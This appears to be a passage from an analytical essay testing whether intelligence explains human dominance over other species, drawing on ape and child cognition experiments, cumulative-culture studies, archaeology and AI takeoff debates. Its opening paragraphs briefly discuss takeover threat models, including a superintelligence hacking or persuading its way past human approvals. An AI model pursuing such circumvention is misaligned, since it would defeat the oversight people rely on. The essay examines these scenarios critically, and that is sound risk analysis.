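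The simulated researchers also work alone, on one test at a time, whereas the advantage in Karnofsky's argument comes from hundreds of millions of copies working at once. Luuk replies that many laboratories can run more tests but can't shorten a test that takes years, or start one that depends on another's result before that result is known. Parallel work also reduces the value of intelligence, because a hundred laboratories could test a hundred independent hypotheses in the time it takes to test one, and would find the good ones without any skill at choosing. Adding parallel work would therefore strengthen the case for numbers and resources more than the case for a superior mind.

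The most important assumption is that no simulated researcher can get round the approvals. Bostrom's superpowers of hacking and persuasion are ways of getting round such barriers. Luuk concedes that restricting access is ultimately futile if every complex system has a flaw leading to decisive access and a superintelligence would find it. He doubts the premise, because a superintelligence would have to find the flaw, have the means to use it, and act before anyone responded, and he thinks each of these depends on how people have built the particular system.

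### What would settle the dispute

Defenders of the second premise need evidence from cases where ability differs but other advantages don't. Adult humans and wild chimpanzees differ in brains, upbringing, tools and numbers, so comparing them can't show which of these differences explain humans' greater power. Better evidence would come from minds that differ before either has had much teaching, from periods when humans had modern brains but few tools, and from contests in which the abler side starts with fewer resources. Even clear evidence that intelligence was necessary for human dominance wouldn't be enough, because the argument about AI works only if intelligence is sufficient, or nearly so, for control by a system that starts with little access.

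Even if culture and technology explain most of human power, critics would still have to explain why they wouldn't also give power to AI systems, which learn from the written record of human culture and can already use much of its technology. The most likely explanation is that people own the laboratories, factories and weapons and can refuse AI systems access to them. This would be reassuring only if a system couldn't get around these restrictions even when it tried, and if people kept testing AI recommendations after the advice had become better than their own judgement.

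## Experiments comparing apes, children and groups of learners

Psychologists comparing children with apes can reduce the effect of upbringing by testing children too young for school. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half.

Researchers compared small children with apes to choose between two explanations of human abilities. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, a larger brain makes people better at every kind of thinking, so children should beat apes by a similar margin on all the tests. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans mainly evolved skills for communicating with other people and learning from them, and each child later uses those skills to acquire the rest. If so, small children should do about as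 well as apes on physical problems but much better on social ones.

The children came from a German city and had been talking for about a year. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia, where people had looked after them. Each participant did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a reward as it moved and choosing the larger of two quantities. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

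| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tests** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tests** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and perceptions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The totals fit the cultural hypothesis well, but the equal scores on causality depend on a single trial. In that trial, participants had to use a stick to reach a reward, and 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. The children did better on the other three causality tasks. Without the stick trial, the children would have scored about 80% on causality and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and her colleagues therefore considered the alternative explanation that humans are unusually good at understanding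 hidden causes in general, including the thoughts behind other people's behaviour.

The children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tests also depends heavily on one task, in which participants watched someone solve a problem and then tried it themselves. Each participant had only three trials of this task. Without it, the lead would fall from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

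The physical tests were probably worse than the social ones at detecting any advantage the children had, because participants could succeed by chance on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. If a reward is under one of two cups, someone who knows where it is 40% of the time and otherwise guesses will score 70%, and someone who knows 60% of the time will score 80%, so guessing halves the difference between them.

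Humans also designed and ran the tests, so the children learned from their own species and the apes from another. Herrmann and her colleagues replied that earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no significant effect when an ape took the human's place. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects, so shyness doesn't explain the apes' low scores. But an animal can do badly on these tests for reasons other than lack of ability. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a version for parrots. The parrots often scored no better than chance, even though the same species had done well in other experiments.

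The children's age also limits the conclusion. They were two and a half, with most of their mental development ahead of them, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems as well. According to the cultural hypothesis, this is because of what people have learned from others, but a brain that takes longer to mature could produce the same pattern. Older children have had both more culture and more time to develop, so testing toddlers can't separate the two explanations.

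These results count against the second premise of the argument from human dominance if it means that humans control other apes because each person solves physical problems better. They count much less against it if intelligence includes the ability to learn, as it does here, because learning from others is a cognitive ability. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to technology, and the experiment suggests which mental skills allow children, but not chimpanzees, to acquire it. Those skills don't bring control by themselves. Herrmann and her colleagues mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, and dogs have not gained control over people.

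### Memory and reasoning in chimpanzees

Some researchers have claimed that chimpanzees are better than people at certain mental tasks. The most famous example is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007) describes how Inoue and Matsuzawa taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. They then compared Ayumu, his mother Ai and nine university students on a harder version. Five numerals appeared briefly before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid.

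The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest time is too brief for the eyes to move around the screen. The students became less accurate as the time got shorter, and so did Ai, who scored below their average. Ayumu did about equally well at all three durations. At 210 milliseconds he was right about 79% of the time, and none of the students was nearly as accurate.

But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Each chimpanzee did ten sessions of 50 trials in this comparison, while each student did one, and Ayumu had been working with numerals since he was four. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice at the task, and they became as accurate as Ayumu. This shows that human memory can do the task, but two people are too few to show how many could learn it. The original claim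 had already spread widely. Collins' blog post *Humans 1, Chimps 0* corrects his own earlier post, which had declared the chimpanzee the winner.

In *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, an excerpt from a 2016 book, the primatologist Frans de Waal still defends Ayumu's record. He writes that Ayumu can remember nine numerals with 80% accuracy and that no human has managed this. The 2007 comparison at fixed speeds used only five numerals, so it can't confirm his claim, and the result from the two trained people can't refute it. De Waal also quotes Matsuzawa, who was dismayed that researchers had trained to beat a chimpanzee at the "one thing" Matsuzawa had found it did better than humans.

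Even if Ayumu remembers numerals better than any human, this gives chimpanzees no power over people. Outperforming people on one kind of mental test is therefore poor evidence that an animal or an AI system could take control.

More recent work has found that chimpanzees can reason about evidence. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments, each with between 15 and 23 chimpanzees, at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, where some of Herrmann's chimpanzees also lived. The researchers hid a piece of apple in one of two containers and gave the chimpanzee a clue about where it was. After the chimpanzee chose, they gave it a second clue that favoured the other container and let it choose again.

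According to ScienceAlert, seeing the apple counted as strong evidence, while hearing something rattle or seeing a few crumbs counted as weak. The chimpanzees tended to change their choice when the new evidence was stronger than the old and to keep it when the new evidence was weaker, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicts. In another test, when what had looked like fruit turned out to be a picture, the chimpanzees discounted it and went back to weaker clues they remembered (Flam, 2025, *Chimps can do something that AI can’t*).

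The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Flam that many animals learn from experience, but that these chimpanzees were also assessing what they did and did not know. This makes it harder to claim that humans control other apes because only humans can reason. It doesn't show that chimpanzees reason as well as adult humans, who use reasoning for much more than choosing between two containers.

Gopnik also objected to the idea that people are born with different amounts of a single substance called intelligence, which she called a "folk idea" that is common among AI researchers but makes no sense in cognitive science. Herrmann's results illustrate her point, because the toddlers would look much smarter than the chimpanzees, or no smarter, depending on which tests one counted. But a species can be ahead on nearly all the abilities that matter for power even if nobody can combine them into one score.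 Flam suggests that people expect a more intelligent AI to dominate them because humans are hierarchical primates who readily connect rank with dominance. That may explain why the argument from human dominance is so persuasive, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### Copying and building on what others do

Learning from others matters most if each learner can add something. Cumulative culture is the improvement of knowledge and techniques over generations, until they reach a level no individual could have invented alone. In 2012 Dean, Kendal and colleagues, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested a small-scale version of it with a puzzle box that had three stages:

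- Sliding a door released a poor reward, which was carrot for the animals and a plain sticker for the children.
- Pressing a button allowed the door to slide further and released a better reward.
- Turning a dial allowed it to slide further still and released the best one, grapes or a large, attractive sticker.

Each stage depended on the one before, so a participant who had copied an easy solution could build on it. The researchers gave the box to whole groups so that solutions could spread. Four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, had it for 30 hours each. One chimpanzee reached the third stage, and four others reached the second. A group of capuchin monkeys had it for 53 hours, and two reached the second stage but none the third. The 35 children, aged three or four and in eight small groups, had only two and a half hours, and 15 of them reached the third stage.

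The researchers counted 23 occasions on which a child taught another, always using words such as "push that button there", and 215 on which a child gave away a sticker. The chimpanzees and monkeys did no teaching of this kind and never gave food away voluntarily. Chimpanzee mothers took food from their offspring more often than the offspring took it from them. Only the children copied what they had just seen more often than they did something else. All fifteen children who reached the third stage had received teaching or stickers or had mostly copied others. Of the eight who solved nothing, seven had received no teaching or stickers and had not mostly copied others.

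Dean and colleagues tested other explanations for the apes' and monkeys' failure and found little support for them. Stealing by other animals didn't seem to discourage those that solved the box, and high-ranking chimpanzees didn't monopolize it. The chimpanzees also kept exploring after finding the easy reward. In four further groups, the researchers trained a female to solve all three stages and let the others watch her, but this helped very little.

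The link between helping and success among the children is only a correlation. Dean and colleagues doubted that success had caused the help, because the child who taught or gave away a sticker was not the one who benefited. But the fifteen successful children came from only five groups. Once one child had solved the box, the group had more knowledge to pass on and more stickers to give away, so success and helping could each have increased the other. The experiment can't show how much the children would have achieved without teaching, because the researchers didn't prevent any of them from teaching.

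It also left open whether chimpanzees can build on what others do if given more time. Victoria Horner, a chimpanzee researcher quoted in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, said that chimpanzees can imitate and help each other but take longer to invent and spread new behaviour. She thought that cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species, if it exists, but that the results did not prove chimpanzees lack it completely.

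Some researchers go further than Dean and colleagues and argue that apes never copy a technique they couldn't have worked out alone. On this view, an ape that sees others using sticks may become interested in sticks, but it still has to work out the method itself. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* cites an experiment that gives this view some support. Five captive chimpanzees that had never seen a demonstration invented part, but not all, of a sequence for modifying a tool.

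van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this view on 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They built a box that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and let it close, after which peanuts came out. The box stood in each group's enclosure for three months with about 75 balls around it. The chimpanzees tried hard to get at the peanuts, and both groups once broke the lid off, but none of them ever worked the drawer.

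The researchers then trained one female from each group and let her use the box in front of the others. Over the next two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned to use it. Each had been nearby for at least nine successful demonstrations before succeeding. The more demonstrations a chimpanzee had seen, the faster it tended to learn. According to the researchers' model, a typical female who had seen ten would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as one who had seen none. But one chimpanzee, Renate, never learned to use the box, despite being nearby for 406 demonstrations.

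The trained females were one of several changes between the two periods. The researchers also moved the box to the mesh of the indoor building, and a person handed out the food instead of a machine. These other changes are unlikely to explain the whole result, because watching was related to learning. However, the researchers couldn't tell whether the chimpanzees had copied the method itself or had only learned which objects to use and where to use them. Their model estimated that between 18.5% and 100% of the learning came from others.

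*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, also from 2024, reports a similar result in an insect. The experimenters used a two-step box intended to be too hard for a bee to open alone, because some bees had opened easier boxes without help. Some had done so even in the experiments of Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, where bees copied whichever of two opening methods a trained bee had used.

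If bumblebees can learn from others what they can't invent, this ability needs neither a large brain nor anything close to human intelligence, and it doesn't give a species much power. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also mention an experiment in which homing pigeons found more efficient routes over several generations as new birds joined, so even gradual improvement is not limited to humans. The chimpanzees and bees passed on a skill that people had taught them and did not need to improve it, whereas the children in Dean's experiment added new steps within hours to what they had learned. Human culture therefore seems to depend on combining several abilities, including invention, accurate copying, teaching and language. *Beyond social learning* similarly warns that concentrating on how animals learn from each other can distract from other mechanisms that help culture accumulate.

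### Group size and the loss of techniques

People learn from each other imperfectly, so a technique can disappear even when everyone wants to keep it. Derex and colleagues proposed that large groups protect against this loss because they are more likely to include someone who copies the technique correctly or improves it. *Experimental Evidence Supporting Larger Groups Required for More Complex Societies* (2013) reproduces their reasoning.

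A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose everyone in a group of n people tries to learn a technique, and each succeeds with probability p. The technique dies out if all of them fail, which has probability

(1 − p)^n

If each learner's chance of acquiring the technique, p, is 0.2, a group of two loses it 64% of the time, while a group of sixteen loses it about 3% of the time. If each generation has to learn it from the last, the larger group has about a 75% chance of keeping it for ten generations, even if its members are no more intelligent than those of the smaller group, which has less than one chance in 20,000.

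Derex and colleagues tested 366 male students in groups of different sizes and concluded that larger groups did better, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Nature reported at the time that this experiment and another published the same year had both found that larger groups were better at keeping and improving knowledge. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found a similar effect among 80 people solving jigsaw puzzles.

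The evidence from the students is less secure than it first appeared. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse, so the disagreement is about how to analyse a group's performance. Even if Derex and colleagues were right, students working briefly in a laboratory are a poor model of a society that has to keep its techniques for centuries.

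These experiments also can't show that group size matters more than ability, because everyone in them was human. In the calculation, a pair of people who each learn the technique 80% of the time lose it only 4% of the time, so they do nearly as well as the group of sixteen. If p is zero, a group of any size loses the technique. Dean and colleagues left group size out of their comparison of species because a larger group helps only if its members already have the abilities that cumulative culture requires. Population size may therefore help explain why some human societies have had more technology than others, but there is little reason to think that a larger population alone would have given chimpanzees the same technology.

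AI systems don't face the same risk of losing what they know. A company can copy a trained system exactly, so every copy starts with everything the original has learned, and two copies are enough to preserve it. Passing on what a copy discovers later is harder, because the other copies must learn it through further training or from written notes, and either could leave something out.

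## The archaeological and ecological record of human dominance

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Most estimates put the number of wild chimpanzees between 170,000 and 300,000, and all the great apes other than humans probably number fewer than a million. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that humans together weigh about 390 million tonnes, and livestock and other domestic mammals about 630 million. Wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes, and wild sea mammals about 40 million.

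A large total weight doesn't by itself give a group of animals control over others. Ants outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined but don't decide what happens to them. The figure for domestic mammals is better evidence of human control, because people decide where those animals live, what they eat, whether they breed and when they die. If intelligence gave humans this power, the two should have appeared at roughly the same time.

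### Modern brains and modern power

The dates below are approximate, and geneticists' estimates for the first range over several million years.

| Years ago | Change | Share of the time since the split |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separate, with brains of about 400 cm³ | 100% |
| 2.6 million | Human ancestors regularly make stone tools | 43% |
| 1.9 million | *Homo erectus* appears, with brains of roughly 600 to 1,100 cm³ | 32% |
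| 300,000 | Early *Homo sapiens*, with brains of about today's size (1,350 cm³) | 5% |
| 60,000 to 15,000 | Modern humans spread from Africa to Asia, Australia, Europe and the Americas | 1% or less |
| 12,000 | Farming begins | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | Writing begins | 0.08% |
| 250 | Industry begins | 0.004% |

People lived by foraging for about 96% of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed, and probably numbered only a few million by the end of that period. Critics use the long gap between the appearance of modern brains and the rise of modern human power as their main evidence. Vinding argues that the great leap in technology came between early humans and today's humans, not between chimpanzees and early humans.

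A defender of the second premise can reply that skulls preserve the size of a brain but not its wiring. Simon Neubauer and colleagues found in 2018 that the human braincase reached its present shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so some important change in the brain may have come late. But it must still have come long before farming. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians reached Australia at least 50,000 years ago, and their descendants learn mathematics and science as well as anyone else. The ability to learn them is therefore presumably at least that old, and predates the first farms by nearly 40,000 years.

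Farming began independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, all within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age. A mutation could not have spread across all those places in time to explain this. A much more likely trigger is a warmer, steadier climate, together with the knowledge of plants that foragers had built up over many generations.

Chapman's claim that people had little more power than chimpanzees for most of their history understates what foragers could do. They controlled fire, made clothes, crossed open sea to reach Australia and lived in the Arctic, while chimpanzees stayed in tropical Africa. Foragers may also have exterminated many of the largest animals on Earth.

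### Extinctions before farming

Between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, a large share of the world's biggest land mammals died out, including mammoths, ground sloths the size of elephants and a wombat-like marsupial that weighed a tonne. Researchers still dispute how much of this was due to hunting and how much to climate, which changed sharply towards the end of the ice age. The case for hunting is strong because the losses were heaviest in the Americas and Australia, where people were newcomers and the animals had no experience of them.

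Hunters could have wiped out a species without being numerous, intending to do so, or noticing the decline in their lifetimes. Very large animals breed slowly, so a small extra loss each year can be enough. If hunting shrinks a population of 100,000 by 1% a year, about 37,000 animals remain after a century and about four after a thousand years.

These extinctions are the best evidence that humans had unusual power before they had farms, cities or writing. They shorten the gap in the critics' timeline but don't close it, since modern-sized brains had existed for well over 200,000 years before most of the losses. People also learn from one another how to make spears and hunt in groups. And exterminating a species takes less power than controlling its numbers, which modern governments can do with deer but foragers could not have done with mammoths.

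Brain size seems to have affected which mammals survived. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 50 extinct species with 291 living ones. The researchers measured the volume inside the skull, because brains don't fossilize. For a given body size, the living species had brains 83% larger on average. The difference fell to 53% when the researchers accounted for the larger group each species belonged to, such as the carnivores or the primates, and to 14% when they accounted for the whole family tree.

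The smallest figure is the most relevant, because related species resemble each other in many ways besides brain size. Armadillos, sloths and kangaroos all come from small-brained groups, and those groups lived mainly in South America and Australia, where animals had never met humans. Their large relatives might have died out whatever their brain size. Dembitzer and colleagues conclude that body size was the most important factor.

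### Large brains in a world that humans dominate

Among living mammals, by contrast, larger brains are associated with a higher risk of extinction. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, compared 474 species using the Red List, the standard international ranking of extinction risk. They used path analysis, which separates the direct effect of one trait on another from effects that pass through a third. Species with large brains for their body size have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, which puts them at greater risk because they replace their losses slowly. Brain size had no direct effect across the whole sample. In the 94 primate species, however, larger brains were associated with higher risk even after the researchers accounted for slow breeding.

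The sample contains too many primates and carnivores and too few rodents and bats, so the result may not hold for mammals in general, but it is consistent with the history of carnivores. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* reports that, over the past 40 million years, carnivore species with twice the brain size had considerably lower odds of dying out, except among the very largest species. Eric Abelson, who led that research, had earlier found that large-brained mammals are now worse off, and he attributes the reversal to humans.

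A large brain may help an animal find food or avoid a familiar predator, but it offers little protection against rifles and bulldozers. The great apes are probably the land animals closest to humans in intelligence, yet every species of them is endangered. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues describe humans as the likely exception, a species whose large brain helped it spread almost everywhere.

It is hard to draw a general rule from human dominance if humans are the exception. The forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* begins by asking for more than one example of a cleverer species controlling a less clever one. Chimpanzees share forests with leopards but don't manage their numbers or clear them from the forest, and leopards quite often kill chimpanzees. The person who started the discussion knew of no place where the most intelligent animal, humans aside, ran the local ecosystem,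 but claimed no expertise.

The leopard is evidence against a simple rule that more intelligence brings more control, but not against a threshold. Intelligence might bring little power until a species can make weapons more effective than teeth and claws, or can pass on what it learns, and an enormous amount after that. Humans would then be the only species past the threshold, and comparisons among the others could not show what lies beyond it. But one case can't show whether there is a second threshold above humans, and the argument from human dominance works only if AI systems either cross another threshold or gain steadily from being further past the first.

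### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the closest to a second case, because they had brains at least as large as ours, made complex tools and lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans arriving there in large numbers. Scott Alexander relies on cases like this in his second way of estimating AI risk, which is to count the times a more intelligent human species replaced another.

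Nobody knows whether modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals. They may have been better at language or at maintaining contact between distant groups, but we can't tell from skulls and stone tools. Modern humans also lived in the Middle East around 100,000 years ago, and Neanderthals lived there after them, so modern humans did not win every time the two species met. The two also interbred, and most people outside Africa get around 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so modern humans absorbed part of the Neanderthal population.

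Some explanations of the Neanderthals' extinction require no difference in ability. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed in a 2017 model that small but steady migration from a larger African population would eventually replace a smaller European one by chance, even if the two were equally capable. In 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated small Neanderthal populations with no competitors. Inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and random swings in births and deaths were together enough to cause extinction within 10,000 years. These models show that population size could have been enough to explain the extinction, not that it was the cause, and a superior way of life might be why the African population was larger. The case is too uncertain to support a general rule about whether intelligence leads to dominance.

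### Henrich's case for culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gave the fullest alternative explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In his view, humans dominate other species because they inherit a huge stock of techniques that no individual could have invented. Most people can learn arithmetic, for example, but very few would have thought of writing numbers with ten digits, including zero.

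Much of his evidence comes from explorers who were stranded in places where local people lived comfortably off the land. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior, where the local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern that is poisonous without careful preparation. The explorers ate it too, but apparently left out some of the preparation steps. They grew weaker even though they ate their fill, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were as intelligent as anyone else, but they lacked the knowledge that local people had built up through several thousand years of trial and error.

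Henrich thinks brains mattered too, and he describes a loop in which culture and genes changed each other. Once people could cook and grind food, they could live with smaller guts, which left more energy for the brain. Larger brains made people better at learning, so they accumulated more techniques, and natural selection then favoured good learners more strongly. A chimpanzee living among the Yandruwandha would not have learned to prepare nardoo. Since intelligence includes the ability to learn, Henrich's account makes it necessary for human power, but he denies that it is sufficient without a long time and many people to learn from.

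It is hard to separate cause from effect in such a loop. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that a trait now special to humans may not have started the process. Chihuahuas are more loyal and less dangerous than wolves, but people bred them that way after they had become pets, so unusual loyalty in their ancestors doesn't explain their domestication. Children's talent for learning from others, shown in the puzzle-box experiments, could likewise be partly a product of culture.

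### Tasmania and the size of populations

If human dominance depends on culture, a population that loses contact with other groups should lose techniques, even if its members remain as intelligent. Henrich argued in 2004 that this had happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, leaving a few thousand people with no outside contact. The archaeologist Rhys Jones had already argued that their technology then slowly declined.

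Henrich's model supposes that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or talent. The average skill z then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill holds steady when N equals e^(α/β − ε), where N is the number of people who can learn from each other, α is the average loss in copying, β measures how widely learners' results vary, and ε is a constant of about 0.577. If α is seven times β, about 620 people can maintain the skill. A harder skill, with α nine times β, requires about 4,550 because it takes many more learners before one is likely to match the master. An isolated population of 4,000 would keep the first skill and gradually lose the second.

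Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and the example. They say the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up is the bone point, about 4,000 years ago and some 6,000 years or more after the island was isolated. Making one requires breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians continued to weave baskets, build seaworthy bark canoes and perform elaborate rituals, all of which are harder to learn. This is a strong objection to the claim that Tasmanians could no longer copy a difficult skill, though it doesn't explain why they abandoned an easy one.

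Vaesen and colleagues also doubted that people in small societies copy the best performer. Children there learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations where children learned only from their parents, population size did not affect skill. A group that gets worse at a technique also need not switch to a simpler one. If disease kills some members of a fishing village and the survivors catch 90 fish a day with their nets instead of 100, they may keep the nets because they have fewer people to feed.

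Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the original model had already included learning from parents. If people copy the best performer a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. This slows change but doesn't alter the population needed to maintain a skill, unless p is zero. The reply is correct for this equation, which assumes that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. If they lose some, learning from parents raises the population needed.

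The two sides also read the evidence from real societies differently. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two supported population size. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had himself found larger and more complex toolkits in larger populations, in a study of 40 groups of farmers and herders (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*). Among hunter-gatherers, according to *Expanding the causal menu*, the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of toolkits better than population density does.

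Henrich and colleagues answered that a group's census size is the wrong measure, because a band of 50 may be learning from thousands of people if neighbouring groups trade and intermarry. Researchers would therefore have to measure contact between groups as well as their size. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because supporters can attribute almost any failed prediction to unmeasured contact. Henrich and colleagues also cited laboratory experiments, but the results of these conflict, as the competing analyses of the student groups showed.

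Even if population size turns out to have little influence on technology, it would not follow that individual intelligence explains the differences between groups. Vaesen and colleagues consider population pressure, specialised trades and environmental risk as alternatives, none of which implies that people in societies with simple tools are less intelligent. Technology can differ greatly between human groups, but these differences seem to have little to do with differences in brains.

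### Whether the step to culture can happen again

Vinding argues that cumulative technology, like language, was a change from zero to one, a first step that nobody can repeat. Humans can still store more knowledge and use more energy, but these would be increases in something they already have. On his view, a machine therefore can't stand in the same relation to people as people do to chimpanzees.

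The change from "zero" to "one" looks less like a single step when other animals and early humans are considered. Chimpanzees and bumblebees can pass on techniques that individuals don't invent on their own, and homing pigeons improve their routes over generations. Early humans progressed very slowly, making similar stone handaxes for more than a million years. Vinding agrees that the leap was gradual and took thousands of years. But a gradual change has no obvious endpoint, and calling the present level "one" doesn't show that there is little room for further progress.

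Large differences in power can also come from increases in quantity. Vinding mentions that humanity uses hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. At 600 quintillion, that is about 2,300 watts per person, some 23 times the roughly 100 watts that a body gets from food. The number of people has also grown more than a thousandfold over the past 12,000 years. Both are increases in something humans already had, but together they separate a few million foragers from a species that can change the climate.

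New kinds of ability have also appeared since language. Nobody could write 6,000 years ago, and writing let people learn from the dead without anyone having to remember what they had said. Exact copying, which is possible with AI systems but not with people, is also a change from zero, though it is unclear whether it is as important as language. Vinding is right that language could be invented for the first time only once, but he doesn't show that nothing comparable remains. His argument is stronger against the idea that a cleverer brain would be enough by itself.

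### How quickly human ability grew

Arguments about how fast AI will improve also draw on this history. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky reads it as evidence that modest changes in a brain can bring very large returns. Humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees, and he thinks they get far more than four times the results in many important respects. Evolution also didn't need exponentially more time for each advance. For example, the stage from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the one before it.

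Yudkowsky also compares the speed of evolution with that of human design. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or around 19,000 years for humans. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. Vinge had made a similar comparison, and both expect machines to bring another such gain in speed.

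Yudkowsky's comparison of returns depends heavily on which period's humans are compared with chimpanzees. A modern engineer achieves vastly more than a chimpanzee, but also much more than a forager 200,000 years ago whose brain was nearly the same size as the engineer's. Most of the difference between the engineer and the chimpanzee therefore comes from what people have accumulated since then. Yudkowsky notes that all the technology in recorded history came from brains of essentially the same design. He takes this to mean that progress can continue for a long time without better brains, while critics cite it as their reason for crediting culture.

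Christiano answered the argument in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Ngo quotes his answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and calls it the changing selection pressures argument. Chimpanzees are bad at making technology, doing science and accumulating culture partly because evolution was not mainly selecting them for these abilities. When human ancestors came under pressure to learn and use tools, they improved quickly, as a breed of racing dogs might at herding once breeders began to select for it. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. Christiano therefore expected weaker systems to be useful long before the strongest ones arrived, with no sudden jump like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

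The archaeological dates fit this only partly. Human ancestors made stone tools for at least 2.6 million years, long enough for natural selection to favour good toolmakers, but their tools barely improved for most of that time. Christiano could say that selection for copying a handaxe well differs from selection for inventing something better. That seems right, but the same could happen in AI. Developers select for what they can measure, such as test scores and sales, so a system might remain poor at a valuable ability until somebody found a way to train it.

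According to a reply to Ngo in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, fairly simple changes must have made apes much better at accumulating culture, since humans evolved. The disagreement is then about whether AI developers would overlook equally simple and powerful changes. Evolution could miss them for millions of years because it doesn't look ahead. Thousands of researchers searching for such changes are less likely to miss them, although they could still find one suddenly.

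Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human history is not evidence for a sudden leap in AI. He says human progress accelerated because culture removed an unusual obstacle. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. AI training has no such obstacle, because developers already keep what a system learns. This weakens the case for one kind of jump, but leaves open growth models in which AI research speeds itself up. Ngo thought that settling the dispute would make little difference to safety work, because even Christiano's "slow" takeoff was much faster than most people expected. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubled in some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

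### What AI systems inherit

Defenders of the argument from human dominance can accept nearly all of Henrich's account and still worry about AI, because AI systems learn from the same accumulated knowledge. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about three billion words in 60 years, while developers train large language models on trillions. These models start with text from the internet, which humans built only after roughly 300,000 years as a species.

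AI systems also avoid several limits that slowed human culture. It takes 20 or 30 years to raise and educate an expert, who then has only a few decades to work. A company can copy a trained system in minutes, and the copy doesn't age. The large-brained mammals that Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues studied are vulnerable because they breed slowly, a disadvantage that AI systems don't share. Millions of copies that shared their discoveries might also build on them faster than any human society has, but critics who doubt that larger populations produce more complex technology have reason to doubt this too.

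One commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* concluded that AI can differ from people only in speed, because a species either accumulates culture or doesn't. Speed alone could be enough for AI to become dominant. If AI systems accumulated knowledge ten times as fast as people have since industry began, they would make the same 250 years of progress in 25. However, much of that knowledge came from building and testing things, so the estimate holds only if AI systems can also speed up the testing.

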